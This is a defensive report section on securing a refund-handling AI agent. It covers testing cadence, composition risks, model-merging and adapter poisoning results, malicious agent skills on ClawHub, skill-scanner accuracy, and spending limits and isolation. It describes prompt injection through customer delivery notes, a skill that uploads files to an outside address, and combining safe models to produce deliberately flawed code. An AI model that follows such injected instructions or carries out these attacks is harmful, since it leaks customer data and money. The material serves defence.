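For a hosted model, the company has to look for changes itself. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. A weekly test with a 1% rate would produce about one every two years. But a real change could go unnoticed for a week or more, which is another reason to keep the refund cap and the random audits.

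### The price of testing and the price of waiting

Repeated testing can be expensive. Kimi's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, which would cost about $720 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour (240 chip-hours). The company's own test of 10,000 complaints might cost $100 at one cent each, but staff would also have to read the failures and decide whether they matter. If every minor edit required all this testing and review, engineers would probably put off useful changes or find ways around the rules.

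Delaying changes also creates a security risk. Suppose the developers of the software that runs the model publish a fix for a flaw. If the company spends two weeks on a full screen before installing it, attackers have two weeks to study the fix and exploit the flaw. The company would do better to install the fix in a copy of the system with the same weights and template, run the short test, and deploy the fix within a day or so. It can run the longer tests afterwards.

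Pinning a component to one version can delay corrections. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends using Kimi K2 only with chat templates updated after a certain date, because older ones cause trouble with tool calls. A company that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the faulty template until somebody noticed the advice, so whoever reviews new versions should also be able to start a new screen.

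New weights can usually wait for the full screen, unless they fix a weakness that attackers are already using. In that case, the company could lower the refund cap or send all refunds to staff while it tests the replacement. With a hosted model, the supplier may set the deadline by announcing when it will retire the old version. The company should start testing the successor as soon as it becomes available, while it can still run both versions on the same complaints.

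## What does screening the parts say about the whole system?

Even if the refund company has screened every component and confirmed that the tested versions are the ones running, the agent can still do harm that none of its components did when tested alone. A component's behavior depends on what it reads, what it is allowed to do and what else the company connects to it.

### One model in two jobs

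The harm a model's mistakes cause depends on what the system lets it do, even when its weights and test score stay the same. For example, a model with no backdoor might wrongly favour a refund in 1% of complaints. If a company handles 1,000 complaints a day and uses the model only to draft replies, staff get ten bad drafts a day, and each one they notice takes a minute to correct. If the company then lets the model issue refunds, and the average refund is $60, the same ten mistakes cost $600 a day, or about $219,000 a year.

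Access to a tool also gives other people a reason to mislead the model. A customer who tricks the drafting model into writing "refund approved" only produces a bad draft that staff can reject, but the same trick gets the customer a refund when the model is connected to the refund tool.

Two components can also pass their own tests but fail when connected. Suppose the account lookup returns each customer's record, including a delivery note that the customer wrote. The lookup passes its test because it returns the right record, and the model passes because the dummy records in its test contain ordinary notes. Once the company connects them, a customer may be able to hijack the agent by putting instructions in the delivery note.

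In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that a model should be analysed together with its tools, memory and permissions. A clean model that is only slightly easy to mislead can do great damage if it has too much authority, and a hidden malicious rule may have no effect in a model that has none. A model on a company's own machine with no network connection can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain.

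### How many combinations are there?

A system with 20 components has

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples.

If each component comes in three versions, there are 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples, not counting different settings. Testing every triple on 10,000 complaints, at $100 per test, would cost about $3.1 million.

The company doesn't need to test most of the possible combinations, because it runs only one at a time and its final tests cover that one. But if each of the 20 components changes once a month, the company will have 240 new combinations to test a year. Suppliers can't test these for the company, since they don't know what else a customer will connect.

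Even a test of the whole system covers only the interactions its inputs trigger. If the agent loads its currency converter only for foreign orders, a test using only domestic complaints provides no evidence about the converter.

### Misusing several safe models

Much of the evidence on combinations comes from studies of deliberate misuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a person could use a capable model that refuses malicious requests together with a weaker one that rarely refuses. In one experiment, the goal in each of 300 cases was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote ordinary code, and the weaker one added the flaw.

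In a coding test by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases, but together they succeeded in 42.7%. Llama's 3.3% includes a trial in which it did both steps itself, so most of the gain came from adding the second model, not from dividing the task. Not every model in the study was safe on its own, since Mistral 7B succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the code, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges.

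These models are now old, but later work extended the idea. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that requests split into innocent-looking parts are harder to flag than ordinary jailbreaks, even for a detector that tracks earlier requests. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) combined the models earlier, by training an open model on a protected model's answers, after which the person needs only the open model.

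An honest company that combines two models isn't in this position, so the success rates don't apply to the refund agent, but the reason for the failures might. If one model summarises complaints and another acts on the summaries, the second may never receive the wording that would have made it refuse. Refusal tests on each model alone would not detect this.

### Files that act only together

A supplier can also divide one planted behaviour between two files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested this with a settings file and a wrapper, the program that prepares a model's input and processes its output. The wrapper altered the model's answers only if it contained a hidden marker and the settings file held matching values. The alteration was harmless, usually a visible banner.

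In tests with fifteen models, the condition worked as designed. The banner appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs from the five main models. Scanning either file, filtering the text or signing only some of the files reduced that rate to 68% to 82%. Scores on most ordinary tasks changed by less than two percentage points, so a benchmark run on the complete bundle would probably not have revealed the alteration.

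The number of models adds less than it seems to, because the wrapper acts after the model has answered. Someone must also supply a secret key when the system starts, so a poisoned download alone wouldn't be enough for the attack. All the code that changes the answers is in the wrapper, where a careful reader might find it. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack unless the supplier is the attacker.

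### Harmless apart, harmful merged

Merging gives an attacker another way to divide a harmful change. In the merging experiments by Zhan and colleagues, one altered model was enough to make a merge with a safe model unsafe. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered both models so that the changes added up when a user merged them. They then measured the share of 520 harmful requests that each version answered.

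| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First model, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second model, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Both originals merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Both altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The merged models are clearly much worse than their parts. But only three of the six altered models are comparable in safety to the originals, although the paper's abstract describes all six that way. For the other three, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by over 20 percentage points. All six also lost between 5 and 16 points on a test of general knowledge. An integrator who compared the altered models with the originals would have had good reason to reject most of them before merging.

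The result also depends on the user merging the two models in similar proportions. With a 90:10 split, the figure for Mistral fell to 46.9%. Li and colleagues report that a merging method designed to preserve safety failed because it gave almost all the weight to one model. That defeats the purpose of merging, but it would leave the user with something close to a single altered model, which is probably much safer than the mixture.

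*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar effect with adapters. Each adapter looks harmless and useful on its own, but a model that combines them stops refusing harmful requests, even without a trigger. Promptfoo's entry on this vulnerability in a database of AI vulnerabilities lists the affected models as Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

Other merging attacks use a component that already contains a backdoor, which a perfect detector could catch before the merge. In *LoRATK*, a backdoored adapter keeps its backdoor when a user merges it with useful adapters. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that one backdoored model can compromise a whole merge. The adapters in *Colluding LoRA*, by contrast, cause harm only when combined.

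A missing refusal is easy to detect. If the refund company merges two adapters, it should be able to find the problem by sending the merged model a few dozen harmful requests. It would miss the problem only if it relied on the suppliers' tests of each adapter.

### Components written in plain language

Agents increasingly use skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions that the agent follows for a particular task, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The refund company might download a skill for handling damaged parcels.

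A skill can be malicious without containing any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet-summarising skill whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". An agent without internet access can't carry out this step, but one with access to the company's accounts could leak customer data. Tool descriptions carry a similar risk, because the model reads them and may treat them as instructions.

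Unit 42 warns that a skill has the agent's full authority. A skill meant only to adjust the tone of replies could therefore also instruct the refund agent to issue refunds. *SoK* (2026), a February survey of agent skills, reports that no scanner at the time checked whether a skill applied to more situations than its purpose required.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a February report by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the registry. The audit found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. Most of the malicious skills told users they had to install another program first, and that program stole passwords and other data. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. By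 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

OpenClaw responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. It later added a card documenting each skill's purpose and origin, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. Its current documentation also lists Tencent's A.I.G scanner, which can't block a skill by itself. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, reviews each skill's instructions, files and permissions along with the scanners' findings. For now, ClawHub also rejects skills containing compiled Python files, because A.I.G can't inspect them.

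The scanners seldom flag the same skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan had classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 were flagged by none of the three scanners.

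This is good evidence that the scanners look for different things, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) defines a clean result as one where no scanner flagged a problem. ClawScan's verdicts come from a language model, and Koc and colleagues had not yet released human judgements to compare them with. They also describe signing skills as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet adopted.

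### How accurate are skill scanners?

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the scanners can use a language model, and the researchers tried each of those with three models.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (rules) | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA), with a language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
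| A.I.G (Tencent) | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco), with a language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The 7.4% figure covers only ClawHub's rule engine, whose findings are one input to ClawScan. There appears to be no published detection rate for ClawHub's whole process. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, which none of the registries in the study uses. With its best-performing model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

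How often skill-vetter's alarms are correct depends on how common malicious skills are in the registry. If 8% of skills were malicious, roughly what Koi found in mid-February, a little over half of the alarms would be correct. If 0.3% were malicious, the share ClawScan reported in May, only about one in 23 would be.

Many of the false alarms occurred because a scanner did not account for a skill's purpose. For example, a scanner blocked a harmless skill that makes phone calls for the user because the skill sends its access key to the service that issued the key. The skill has to do this to log in. Scanners also detected some malicious instructions and then dismissed them, which accounts for 324 of A.I.G's 412 misses across the three models. An integrator should therefore read the findings as well as the verdict.

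Scanning also appears to leave many malicious skills in live registries. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in seven registries, and two of its authors read them and judged 400 malicious. It found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already ran security checks.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports a case from November in which two files were dangerous only together. The skills carried a genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When it ran, it loaded a malicious library from the same folder. One of these skills was still on a public registry with a "pass" from three security audits.

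A skill can also change after a company has checked it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied popular skills and only later added code to steal credentials. The refund company should pin a skill to one version, as it does with a model.

### When a part can't be cleared

The company will sometimes want a component that it can't clear. Reducing the component's authority is often the most practical of the options Brandes gives, because it limits the damage even if no one finds the fault.

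The refund agent's limits belong in ordinary code outside the model. The refund tool can check that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. It can send money only to the original payment card. An attacker with a secret phrase could then get back no more than the price of a real purchase.

The company could also let the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and no more than $10,000 in total each day. The largest possible loss from unapproved refunds is then

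daily limit × days before someone stops the agent.

If that takes three days, the loss can't exceed $30,000, even if the model has a backdoor that every scanner missed. A person decides on larger refunds. That works only if there are few enough to read properly and the person can see the order itself as well as the model's summary.

Isolation limits what a fault can reach. Each conversation should have access only to that customer's account, and the machine running the model should have no general internet access. Agents that share messages or memory should also be separated. Suppose a system has service agents and warehouse agents, and each hijacked agent passes a malicious instruction to an average of 0.6 agents in its own group and 0.5 in the other. Within either group alone, the instruction would die out, because each hijacked agent misleads fewer than one other on average. With the groups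 connected, each misleads 1.1 others, so the instruction spreads. In a similar example by Matsuoka, also with assumed figures, isolation and limits on stored memory cut the rate of spread from 1.092 to 0.381.

Monitoring should cover actions as well as text. A sudden rise in refunds, or several refunds to one customer, is visible in the payment records even if every reply looks normal. The company also needs a tested replacement for the model, which could be a queue of requests for staff to handle. Replacing the model may not be enough if the malicious instruction is in a skill or in the agent's saved notes, so the company also has to restore those from clean copies that the agent cannot access.

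As of early August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of a dormant instruction that spread through many agents and then destroyed data on command. Separate parts of that chain have appeared in research and in real incidents. These precautions are worth taking anyway, because they also limit ordinary mistakes.

### More authority needs more evidence

Brandes scores authority by how a component is used, not by the component itself, so the same software image might score 1 in a disposable sandbox and 3 in a live system. The refund company could apply this to its model as follows, with each row adding to the evidence in the rows above.

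| What the model may do | What a failure could cost | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies, with no account access | Staff time and some bad letters | File scan and tests on ordinary complaints |
| Look up the current customer's account | That customer's details | Pinned files and hijacking tests |
| Refund up to $50, within the daily limit | Up to $10,000 a day | Known origin, replayed complaints and a trial alongside staff |
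| Refund any amount | No fixed limit | More than current checks can supply |

The claim in the last row cannot be established, because no available check can rule out a planted trigger and an attacker could wait until a staged release is over before using it.

### Do tight limits remove the value?

One objection to restricting a component heavily is that doing so removes the abilities that make it useful. OpenClaw makes the related point in its documentation that many useful tools need passwords, local commands or outside services, so a tool's power alone isn't a sign of malice.

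The value lost to the limits depends on the job. Suppose staff spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 daily complaints, or 100 hours in all, and approving a decision the model has prepared takes two minutes. If staff approve every decision, the company saves 67 hours a day. If 70% of complaints fall under the $50 limit and need no approval, it saves 90. Removing the limit would save only ten more hours a day, which is too little to justify an unlimited possible loss.

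The objection is much stronger for an agent that writes software, because one that can't run commands or edit files is nearly useless. But the company can give that agent wide powers inside a disposable copy of the code, then review its changes before they reach the live system. Refunds are harder to handle this way because the money leaves at once. The closest equivalent may be to hold each payment for a few hours so that staff can cancel a suspicious batch.
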